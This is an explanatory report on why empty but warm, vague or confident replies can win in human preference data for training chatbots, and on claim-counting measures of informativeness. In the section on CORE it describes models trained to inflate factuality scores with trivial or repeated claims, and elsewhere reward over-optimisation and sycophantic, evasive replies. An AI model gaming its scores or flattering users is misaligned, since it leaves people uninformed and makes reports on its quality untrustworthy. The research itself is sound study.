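# Content-Free but Highly Rated Responses in Human Preference Data

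## How preference data is made and what counts as a content-free response

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements about which of two answers is better, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the people judging, known as raters, are paid, and others are users voting on replies a chatbot has just given them. Content-free responses are answers that win these comparisons by being warm, reassuring, broad or self-assured while telling the user almost nothing. Because RLHF moves a model towards whatever raters favour, researchers have looked for such responses in public rating data, in the scoring models trained on that data, and in the behaviour of finished chatbots, with mixed results. In most of the datasets they have audited, raters prefer concrete answers on average but favour empty ones in identifiable subsets of the data.

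### From a comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label that records which response a rater preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen response names Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The rejected response attributes the colour to how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". This is an easy case because the emptier response has no other quality that might appeal to a rater.

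Real collections involve more steps. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons released by the chip company NVIDIA. The team took prompts from public logs of chatbot conversations, generated a response to each from two different models, and asked three to five raters to compare the responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justify their score in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 raters took part. The team then kept the three scores per comparison that agreed most, threw out comparisons where even those three differed by more than two points, and rounded the average. So if four raters gave −2, −2, −1 and 3, the record would show −2, with no sign that one rater strongly preferred the other response.

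Rating scales differ between datasets. Some have five points with a tie in the middle, Anthropic's early work used eight points and no tie, and many products offer only a thumbs up or down. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that training commonly reduces these ratings to a binary signal of which response won. Lambert adds that a chosen response need not be correct or even good, as long as it is preferred to the alternative shown. An empty answer can therefore enter the data as "chosen" because the other answer was garbled or false, even if no rater liked its emptiness.

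The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that gives any response a score. In the most common design it is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater would pick A about 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice, which is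 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training moves the two scores apart if the rater picked A, and moves them together much more strongly if the rater picked B, because that choice was less expected.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this recipe for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to train the initial model. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater to save money, so the scores reflect a fair amount of individual taste.

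Only then does the language model itself train against the score. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Nobody rates the responses at this stage. The InstructGPT team used some 31,000 prompts for it without any human labels. What the algorithm maximises, averaged over prompts, is

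r(response) − β × log(p_new / p_start)

where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, p_start is the probability that the model gave it before this stage, and β sets how much the difference costs. The second term keeps the model near its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation, in which a model drives up its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

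### One number for everything

That single score has to reflect everything raters liked or disliked about a response. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among its ingredients, along with the rater's culture and the layout of the rating screen. Because the score combines all of these, a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. If raters pick the warmer of two otherwise equal responses 55% of the time, the best-fitting scores give warmth a bonus of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A warm response would then tie with a rival whose substance is worth 0.2 more, and no one could tell why from the score alone.

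The label loses just as much information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one rater may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as actionable. If two of them disagree about whether a kind reply is better than a practical one, they may have answered different questions, and the usual reward cannot record their disagreement.

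Ratings also seem to follow features nobody asked the raters about. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Length, formatting and refusal language tracked the ratings at least as closely as text-based proxies for the stated qualities did, though the roughness of those proxies may explain some of this result. Still, participants who valued a quality tended to favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it.

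Some training signals don't depend on taste. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem and label the pair without a human rater, and an empty response fails the check. Human preference is mostly used where no such check exists, as with explanations and advice, which is also where a pleasant non-answer is hardest to catch.

### Five ways to say almost nothing

In this report, a response's informativeness is the amount of information it contains that is relevant to the question and not already in it. A content-free response contains almost none, whatever its length or tone.

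Suppose someone writes, "The basil on my kitchen windowsill keeps turning yellow. What am I doing wrong?" An informative reply might be, "Probably overwatering. Push a finger into the soil and water only when the top two centimetres are dry, and check that the pot drains." This reply gives a likely cause, a way to test it and a remedy in about two dozen words. The replies below give none of these.

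| Form | Reply to the basil question |
|---|---|
| Validation without advice | "It's so disheartening to watch a plant struggle after all the care you've put in. The fact that you're asking shows what a thoughtful grower you are." |
| Broad statements without specifics | "Basil needs the right balance of light, water and nutrients. Small changes to its environment can make a real difference to its health." |
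| Assertion without support | "Your basil will absolutely recover. Experts agree that the proven methods work every time." |
| Evasion | "There are many views on houseplants, and every home is different. Is there something else I can help with today?" |
| Padding | "Yellowing means that leaves which used to be green have become yellow. When this happens to basil on a windowsill, the basil there is no longer as green as it was." |

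Validation is language that affirms the user's feelings, views or choices. It overlaps with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, but a sycophantic reply isn't always content-free. It can be full of specific claims that support the user's mistaken theory about basil, in which case the problem is that the claims are false.

The second form is vagueness. A quick test for it is to swap the subject and see whether the response is still true, as the reply about light, water and nutrients would be of a fern. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines vagueness as broad statements that touch on many aspects superficially instead of giving concrete information that addresses the query. In its example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk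 of diabetes. The vague answer mentions more benefits, but a reader learns less from its claims that exercise "helps with weight" and "supports health".

Assertion without support is the least clear-cut of the five forms. "It's overwatering, no question" gives no grounds, but it has some content because it names a cause the user can check. An unsupported assertion counts as content-free only when it offers nothing but confidence, as in the reply that mentions proven methods without saying what they are.

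An evasive response avoids the question without giving a reason or any help. Hedges, which are words that weaken a claim, can also be used to avoid a question, though many report real uncertainty. One InstructGPT reply falls between evasion and justified hedging. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it, listed factors such as the weight of the ball, and offered outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode completely. The reply includes that possibility, but with more doubt than the question called for.

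Padding is easy to confuse with length, but strictly it means words that add no information, as in the basil reply whose explanation for yellow leaves is that they are yellow. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate verbosity by expanding a short sentence on exercise into a ponderous long one, but the long version also adds information, mentioning jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the stress hormone cortisol.

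Actual responses mix these forms, and people have trouble telling such categories apart. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study a related set that includes "empty rhetoric" (fluent text without substance), "weasel words" (vague qualifiers that dodge a firm statement) and unverified claims. When they asked people to identify these in chatbot replies, agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Majority votes were more usable, since a language model prompted with the same definitions matched them 70% to 90% of the time. Because individual agreement is so low, the five forms are best treated as a rough guide for reading responses, and emptiness is better measured by something easier to count, such as the number of separate claims in a response.

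### What does not belong

A response can be short without being content-free. "Paris" is a complete answer to a question about the capital of France, even if a rater might prefer a version that also mentions the Eiffel Tower.

A response that admits ignorance is not content-free if it says why. For example, a model asked who won the Euro 2024 football tournament may reply that its knowledge stops in May 2023, before the tournament took place. Wang and colleagues' guidelines told raters not to penalize such a reply, as long as the explanation was right. The user learns that this model cannot help and that a newer source can. A reply such as "I can't say, there are so many factors" gives the user no comparable information.

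A wrong but specific answer does not count as content-free. One example in the same guidelines is a response stating that England won that final, on 14 July 2024 in Berlin. The date and city are right, but the winner, the one point that mattered, is wrong (it was Spain). The response still makes a specific claim, which a rater with a search engine can find to be false. Paltering, which Liang and colleagues define as literally true statements meant to mislead, does not count as content-free either. A sales reply that quotes a fund's strong past returns and leaves out the risks is dishonest, but it does give the user information.

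Warmth needs the most careful judgment because it is so often appropriate. For many people, "How frustrating, after all that care. It's probably overwatering, so let the top of the soil dry out first" is a better reply than the instruction alone, and it loses no information. Warmth is a fault only when it replaces content the user asked for. Someone who writes that their dog died this morning and that they just want to tell somebody has asked for no facts, so a kind reply without advice answers them fully. The clear failures are replies that give only sympathy to someone who asked how to do something.

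The worry about content-free responses involves three questions: whether raters prefer them to informative ones when length is held constant, whether reward models exaggerate whatever preference the raters have, and whether language models trained against those scores give emptier answers as a result. The answer to one question does not settle the next. Raters might favour concrete answers overall while a reward model still scores vague ones too highly, and a language model might never learn to produce the responses that its reward model overrates.

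## How to measure how much a response says

Each of these questions requires a measure of informativeness that a program can apply to thousands of responses. Length is a poor measure because padding makes a response longer without adding information. Most better measures come from research on factual errors, where researchers usually split a response into single claims and check each one. But an empty answer can easily be true, so these measures need some adjustment to identify content-free responses.

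### Counting claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied this approach to biographies that chatbots had written. They broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and had annotators look up every fact in Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 such facts each, of which Wikipedia supported 58% on average. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version in which a language model does the splitting and the checking. The score is a precision, meaning the share of claims that hold up:

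precision = S / (S + N)

S is the number of claims that the source supports, and N is the number that it doesn't. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or declining more questions. For example, a biography consisting of one true sentence scores 100%.

LongFact, a 2024 benchmark of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, therefore adds a measure of quantity. Its checking program, SAFE, looks up each claim with Google Search and computes

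recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with F1 set to 0 when S is 0. Nobody can list every fact that a good long answer ought to contain, so K stands in for the list. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes it as the number of supported facts up to which a user cares about getting more. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and lies closer to the lower of the two. In the LongFact results that *HalluLens* (2025) reports, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of any model, 92.8%, but its F1 at K = 64 was only 73.5%, against 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. Haiku's claims were accurate, but there were too few of them.

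FActScore and SAFE extract every claim in a response for checking, even those nobody could look up, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV," which SAFE extracted. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state in enough detail to check, and skips advice, fiction and opinion. The extracting model also receives the neighbouring sentences, so that it can replace "he" with a name. Three people compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

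VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for instance, runs it with GPT-5 as the checking model. Its successors are mostly attempts to make the same procedure more efficient. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds it up, and *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, searches only when the model isn't confident of a verdict, and keeps the evidence for reuse.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked how far VeriScore can be trusted by having two team members label the same 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled, and VeriScore matched their shared verdicts 84% of the time. It was more reliable when it accepted a claim than when it rejected one, as the annotators confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. When VeriScore rejects a claim, its search has often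 found nothing useful.

The choice of settings matters even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 percentage points. Two runs of the claim extractor produced identical lists for fewer than half of the responses. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered one model's F1 on the same biographies from 0.44 to 0.33. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the responses being compared, so a response's F1 can change depending on which others are included. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) argues that the median is a poor estimate of how many claims a full answer should contain, so it drops K and reports the number of supported claims directly. A study of preference pairs only needs to compare two answers to the same prompt under the same settings, which these measures still allow, though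 a difference of one claim may be noise.

### How a vague answer gets full marks

Suppose someone asks, "What can you tell me about the Suez Canal?" and K is 6. A specific answer might be: "It's in Egypt and joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. It opened in 1869, has no locks and is 300 kilometres long. Ferdinand de Lesseps's company dug it." That makes six claims, one of which is wrong, since the canal is about 193 kilometres long. A vague answer might be: "The Suez Canal is a waterway in Egypt. People built it, and ships travel along it. It has a history, and it matters to trade." That also makes six claims, all true.

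| Answer | S | N | Precision | Recall at 6 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Vague | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vague, without trivial claims | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The vague answer scores higher until someone removes the claims that hold for practically any canal. That leaves only the claim that the canal is in Egypt, and the answer's F1 drops to 0.29. The specific answer keeps all six claims and its score of 0.83. The vague answer would still score higher on precision alone, because its one remaining claim is true. Removing trivial claims therefore helps only if the measure also counts how many claims remain.

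Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that this is easy to exploit. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write biographies made of obvious facts, and its FActScore rose from 54% to 83%. When they trained it to repeat easy facts in different words, it scored 78%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82% by stating obvious facts.

Their remedy, Core, sits between the splitting and the checking, and starts from a list of "bleached" claims that are true of almost anything in the subject area. For biographies the list might include that the person exists, breathes and is famous. A language model then estimates how probable each claim in the response is, given only the bleached ones, and the claim gets the weight

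weight = −log P(claim | bleached claims)

A claim with a probability of 0.99 weighs about 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.05 weighs about 3. A program then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim follows from another. It also drops any claim that follows directly from a bleached claim. "He is a professional footballer" and "He plays in a football league" would probably count as one claim. The same rule penalizes answers that cover every possibility. If a response asserts that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, its ordinary precision is 50%, but Core keeps only the combined claim, which is false, so the score is 0.

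With Core, the scores for obvious biographies fell from 83% to 36% and those for repetitive ones from 78% to 22%, while the scores for Mistral's normal biographies changed little, from 54% to 50%. GPT-2's obvious biographies dropped below 1%. The experiment shows that the loophole exists and that Core narrows it, but it used texts from models trained to cheat, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbot answers benefit from the loophole. Core also needs a bleached list for each subject, written by a person or a prompted model, and a preference dataset covers many subjects.

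Claims can also be specific and true but irrelevant. Amatya and colleagues trained a model on a reward that counts supported claims, then asked it for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The response contained a disclaimer that the model had no information about Suarez, followed by a description of what garden designers do and the names of some famous ones. Nearly all of that was supported. They found such filler in about two fifths of long answers, including those from the model before this training. Discarding it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general factual questions. Those drops are upper limits because the language model used to remove filler discarded too many claims. Human annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to discard one.

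An answer can stay on topic and still leave out the one thing the user wanted. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o write answers to 6,733 questions and then delete the most important piece of information from each answer. When the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the shortened answer no longer mentioned the Apache but still described his resistance to American and Mexican campaigns. On questions with a single right answer, the average FActScore was 82.6% before the deletion and 82.8% after it. The team's own measure is the share of vital facts, as marked by a language model in the source documents, that appear in the answer. That share fell from 52% to 27%.

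Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) replace K altogether in *Beyond Precision*. They retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of facts from them, and have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic. Recall is the share of the important facts that the response covers. On one set of prompts drawn from web pages, the evidence supported 33% of GPT-4o-mini's claims, but its answers covered only 7% of the facts on the list. This method comes closest to measuring what a user learns, though it requires a search and many model calls for every prompt. An answer also gets no credit for good points that the documents omit.

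### Truth and informativeness as separate scores

F1 also fails to distinguish empty answers from answers whose claims are all false. A response with six specific but false claims has S = 0 and so an F1 of 0, the same as a response that makes no claims. A search for content-free responses has to separate the two, because the first response misinforms the user rather than telling them nothing.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) scores each answer separately for truthfulness and informativeness. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, invite answers based on popular misconceptions. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replies "No comment" is perfectly truthful. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered the mirror question with "You smash a mirror",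 which is true but useless, while the largest gave the false answer that you would have seven years of bad luck.

The best GPT-3 setup gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The other 37% were truthful but uninformative, nearly twice the share that were both. In the human baseline, 94% of answers were truthful and 87% were both truthful and informative.

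Benchmarks of short factual questions now commonly sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, which shows how often a model abstains if all three figures are reported. Amatya and colleagues found a case where accuracy was misleading because the calculation left out refusals. Training a model to be more factual raised its accuracy on a set of 500 hard questions from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

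The simplest way to apply the same principle to preference pairs is to count each response's relevant, non-trivial claims, true or not, and to record separately the share that are supported.

### Asking a language model to judge

A simpler option is to ask a language model whether the whole response is vague or empty, without analysing its individual claims. Liang and colleagues did this in their work on "machine bullshit". They gave OpenAI's o3-mini short definitions of four categories and had it mark each as present or absent. They used the labels mainly to compare models before and after RLHF.

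The check on the judge used 30 conversations in which an AI assistant promotes or advises on something, often something with a known flaw. For each conversation and each category, ten people decided whether the category applied, for a total of 1,200 participants. A tie counted as "present".

| Category | Agreement among people (Krippendorff's alpha) | Judge matches the majority | The same, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) |
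|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70% | 0.41 |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83% | 0.21 |

Alpha and kappa both run from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). A judge can match people 70% to 90% of the time even when they hardly agree with each other, because it is compared with the majority vote of ten people, and individual quirks partly cancel out in a vote. The Spearman–Brown formula for pooled ratings gives a rough idea of how much. If one rater's reliability is 0.18, the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.69. If it is 0.03, the average of ten reaches only about 0.24. So the majority opinion is usable for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, but mostly not for weasel words. The 83% agreement for weasel words is also less impressive than it looks, because one label was so common in that category that a kappa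 of 0.21 implies the judge and the majority would have agreed on about 79% of the conversations by chance.

The sample was also small. The 70% figure comes from 21 of 30 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 83%. The judge matched people every time at least eight of the ten agreed, but those are the easy cases. In a follow-up, 300 people saw the judge's verdicts and reasoning, and they endorsed the verdicts in 89% to 96% of individual responses. Liang and colleagues concede that seeing the verdict first probably swayed people.

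These figures are good enough for comparing large groups of responses, but not for establishing that any particular response is content-free. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time, both on responses with empty rhetoric and on responses without it. If empty rhetoric is really 20 percentage points more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones, the judge's labels will show a gap of 8 points. That gap is smaller than the real one but in the right direction, and a few thousand pairs are enough to detect it. The comparison becomes unreliable if the judge's error rates differ between chosen and rejected responses, for example because it labels long responses empty more readily and chosen responses tend to be longer.

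People agree much better on narrower questions. When Song and colleagues asked three annotators whether search results supported a claim, all three gave the same verdict on 82% of 50 claims, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.73. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, annotators agreed on whether a claim was relevant to the prompt for 84% of claims, or 0.54 after correction for chance. The annotators must account for part of the difference from Liang and colleagues' figures, since the auditors were researchers following written rules, while Liang's participants were members of the public who spent five minutes on the task. Still, asking a judge whether a claim answers the question looks better than asking whether the response is empty.

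### Searching a dataset for suspect pairs

These pieces fit together into a search. For each response in a preference pair, a language model lists the claims and drops those that repeat the prompt, repeat each other, are trivial or are off topic. Call the number of remaining claims n, and the share of them with support p. Next, label the two responses A and B at random, so that the chosen one isn't always A, and fit a regression:

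log-odds(A preferred) = b0 + b1 × (n_A − n_B) + b2 × (p_A − p_B) + b3 × (log length_A − log length_B)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with each response's score written as a sum of measurable features. The coefficient b1 shows whether raters favour the more informative response when accuracy and length are the same. If b1 were 0.1, five extra claims would add 0.5 to the log-odds and raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 62%. A negative b1 would mean that raters prefer the emptier response. Responses with no claims need a separate marker, because p is undefined for them and the result can depend on the value the analyst fills in. In one test by Amatya and colleagues, a model that mostly gave one-word answers had a precision of 10% if empty responses counted as zero and 78% if they were left out.

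Liang and colleagues used this kind of regression for another purpose, to estimate how each of their four categories affected the quality of shoppers' decisions with the other three held fixed. Before RLHF, unverified claims clearly lowered decision quality (a coefficient of −0.58), whereas empty rhetoric had no detectable effect (0.11, standard error 0.10). Entering the categories together matters because a reply with one of these faults often has others, and testing each fault separately would mix its effect with theirs.

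Length needs controlling for a similar reason. Responses with more claims are usually longer, and if raters like long responses for their own sake, b1 would absorb that preference. The control is imperfect, since it takes words to add a claim and in many pairs the two differences go together. A sensible check is to rerun the analysis on pairs whose lengths are within, say, 10% of each other. It is also worth fitting the regression separately for different kinds of prompt, because a positive average can hide a topic where b1 is negative. (Some audits let a program propose the features instead of starting from informativeness.)

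The regression describes the dataset as a whole. To find individual pairs, a researcher can list those in which the chosen response makes clearly fewer claims than the rejected one, perhaps at least three fewer, but is similar in length and no more accurate. The list can then be sorted by the regression's predicted probability of each choice, lowest first.

Someone then has to read the flagged pairs, because most of them may be false alarms. If 500 of 10,000 pairs really have a content-free winner, and the search catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will return 400 real cases and 950 false ones. The share of real cases can be estimated by reading a random 100 of the flagged pairs, mixed with some unflagged pairs and with the raters' choices hidden. If 30 of the 100 are real, the true share is probably between 22% and 40%. The unflagged pairs give a rough idea of how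 many cases the search misses. For each flagged pair, the reader should also note why the emptier response might have won, since the other one may have ignored an instruction or been unpleasant to read. Written justifications from the raters, like those collected for HelpSteer3-Preference, make this easier.

### Where the search misleads

VeriScore skips advice, so it would leave out most of the informative reply about the yellowing basil, while it could count several verifiable claims in the vague reply about light, water and nutrients. Removing trivial claims lowers the vague reply's score to roughly zero but doesn't raise the informative reply's score. How-to questions require counting something other than checkable facts, such as causes, steps or tests that the user could act on, and there is much less evidence on how well people or models agree when they count those.

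Responses to creative requests contain almost no claims to count. Song and colleagues found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's short stories, compared with 2.24 in its answers to LongFact prompts. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so they contained about one claim each. A story can be vague, with stock characters and a generic setting, but a difference of one claim between two stories doesn't measure that vagueness. It makes more sense to exclude creative prompts than to record thousands of near-ties.

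In emotional conversations, the search can flag good choices as suspect. Suppose a user only wants to tell somebody about their dog's death, and the rater prefers a kind reply with no claims to one listing five facts about pet bereavement. The search would flag that choice, although the rater chose well. Sorting prompts by what the user asked for removes the clearest of these cases, but not mixed ones, such as a grieving user who also asks how to explain the death to a four-year-old. A reply that offers only sympathy leaves that question unanswered, and only someone reading the reply is likely to notice.

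Justified abstention is the hardest case to automate. FActScore leaves abstentions out, VeriScore gives them zero, and TruthfulQA counts them as true but uninformative. None of these treatments distinguishes a model that explains why it can't answer from one that is dodging the question. In a preference pair, the rejected response provides a partial test. If it confidently made up an answer, the rater had good reason to prefer the honest refusal, and the pair should be removed from the list. If it gave the correct answer with support, the refusal deprived the user of that answer, and the pair should be examined more closely even if the refusal included a polite explanation.

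## Why raters sometimes prefer the emptier response

Some content-free responses win because the other response was false, rude or garbled. It is harder to explain why a rater would prefer an empty answer to an informative one with no obvious flaws. A rough model of the rater's choice helps to distinguish several possible explanations.

### A model of the choice

The model is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented and come from none of the studies below. Suppose a rater gives a specific claim a credit of g for answering the question. The claim is true with probability p. When it is false, the rater notices with probability d and takes off a penalty L. On average, the claim is therefore worth

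g − (1 − p) × d × L

A vague claim earns a smaller credit, v, but no rater ever catches it in an error, because almost nothing could make it false.

Suppose a specific claim about a hard question has an even chance of being right (p = 0.5), with g = 1, v = 0.3 and L = 3. To a careful rater who catches 60% of errors, the claim is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.1 on average, less than the vague claim's 0.3. To a rater who catches only 20%, it is worth 0.7, so this rater prefers the specific claim even though such claims are false half the time. On hard questions, therefore, raters favour vagueness when they can check the answers and confident invention when they can't. On an easy question, with p = 0.9, the specific claim is worth at least 0.7 to any rater, however careful.

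In general, the vague claim wins when (1 − p) × d is greater than (g − v) / L, which is about 0.23 with these numbers. The penalty L has to be fairly large, because if it were below 0.7, the vague claim would lose even to a claim that was certainly false and that the rater was certain to recognize as false.

The formula also leaves out that a rater may give a vague reply extra credit for kindness, or may stop reading before reaching the specific claim.

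### Errors that raters miss

How often raters catch errors depends partly on tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had five language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries. They included a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and uncertain "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". One group of paid online raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Another group marked errors, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of about 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rate.

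| Requested tone | Average quality score | Raters marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Errors caught, at most | Worth of a 50–50 specific claim in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.95 | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 0.15 |
| No instruction | 3.75 | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 0.68 |
| Assertive | 3.84 | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 0.87 |

The "errors caught" column divides the raters' figure by the researchers' figure. The result is an upper limit because some of the raters' marks were probably false alarms. With these values of d in the model, a claim that is 50% likely to be true scores lower than a vague one (0.3) when the tone is timid, but much higher when the tone is authoritative.

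These figures are rough because they concern whole responses and combine the verdicts of several raters, and because the researchers' percentages correspond to only about 50 or 60 responses for each tone. Still, the raters marked the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most.

The quality scores are harder to interpret. An assertive tone raised them by only 0.09 points, while a cautious tone lowered them by 0.80, so raters seem to have disliked a show of ignorance more than they liked extra confidence. But the cautious instruction also removed content. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter. When one model was asked how to make sloe gin under the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about it and outlined how to make ordinary gin instead. Under the assertive instruction it gave a recipe, which a rater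 may have preferred simply because it answered the question. Across all the responses, perceived assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues couldn't determine whether confident answers seem better or good answers seem more confident.

An earlier experiment in the same paper estimated how much each kind of fault lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it by 0.95 points, going off topic by 0.60, and making a factual error by only 0.35. So the raters didn't reward non-answers as such. But a vague reply in a confident tone could avoid the deductions for both refusal and factual error, because it looks like an answer and contains nothing to mark as false.

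Padding may also benefit from an assertive tone. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive responses, while the raters marked it in 1.2%. Without a tone instruction, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. The 10.5% comes from about six responses, so it is weak evidence, but raters can notice repetition without looking anything up. If the gap is real, confident prose made the raters read less critically.

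Experiments in which people use chatbot answers rather than rate them also suggest that d is often low. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes work by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania, who gave people reasoning and knowledge questions with ChatGPT available. Their 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. They behaved much like the careless rater in the model. Friendliness may also lower d. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong.

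People catch more errors when they have an incentive to be accurate. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, asked 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and let them decline to answer any question. With AI available, almost nobody declined. Participants answered correctly about a third as often as without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, participants followed the advice less and answered more accurately, though they still declined far less often than people without AI.

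In a much older study, *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) coached an actor to give an almost contentless talk on game theory in medical education, made up of double talk, invented words and contradictions. He delivered it with charm as Dr Myron L. Fox. The 55 listeners, who included psychiatrists, psychologists and teachers, gave mostly favourable ratings. But they heard no real lecture for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether they would have preferred one.

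Later researchers varied delivery and content separately. In *Educational Seduction*, Abrami, Leventhal and Perry (1982) pooled these experiments and found that an expressive delivery raised ratings substantially but learning only a little, while extra content raised learning substantially but ratings only a little. These experiments are closer to what a rater does when comparing two chatbot responses. The results imply that ratings can be a poor guide to how much someone learned, but not that audiences dislike content. As with the AI advice, incentives made a difference. In *Effects of Expressiveness, Content Coverage, and Incentive on Multidimensional Student Rating Scales*, Marsh and Ware (1982) reanalysed one of the experiments and found that delivery affected ratings less when students had a reason to learn the material.

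### What a pleasant reply earns

Validation could help an empty response even when the informative one contains no errors, because it adds to v. If sympathy adds 0.5 in the model, the vague reply rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and even the careless rater, who values the specific claim at 0.7, prefers the vague reply.

In *Does AI encourage lax thinking …?*, Hall and Hart (2026) tested how people respond to validation. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the user's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, while those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their own thoughts in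 more depth. The default chatbot's effects on both enjoyment and engagement were close to those of the affirming one. Lee (2026) summarises the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*.

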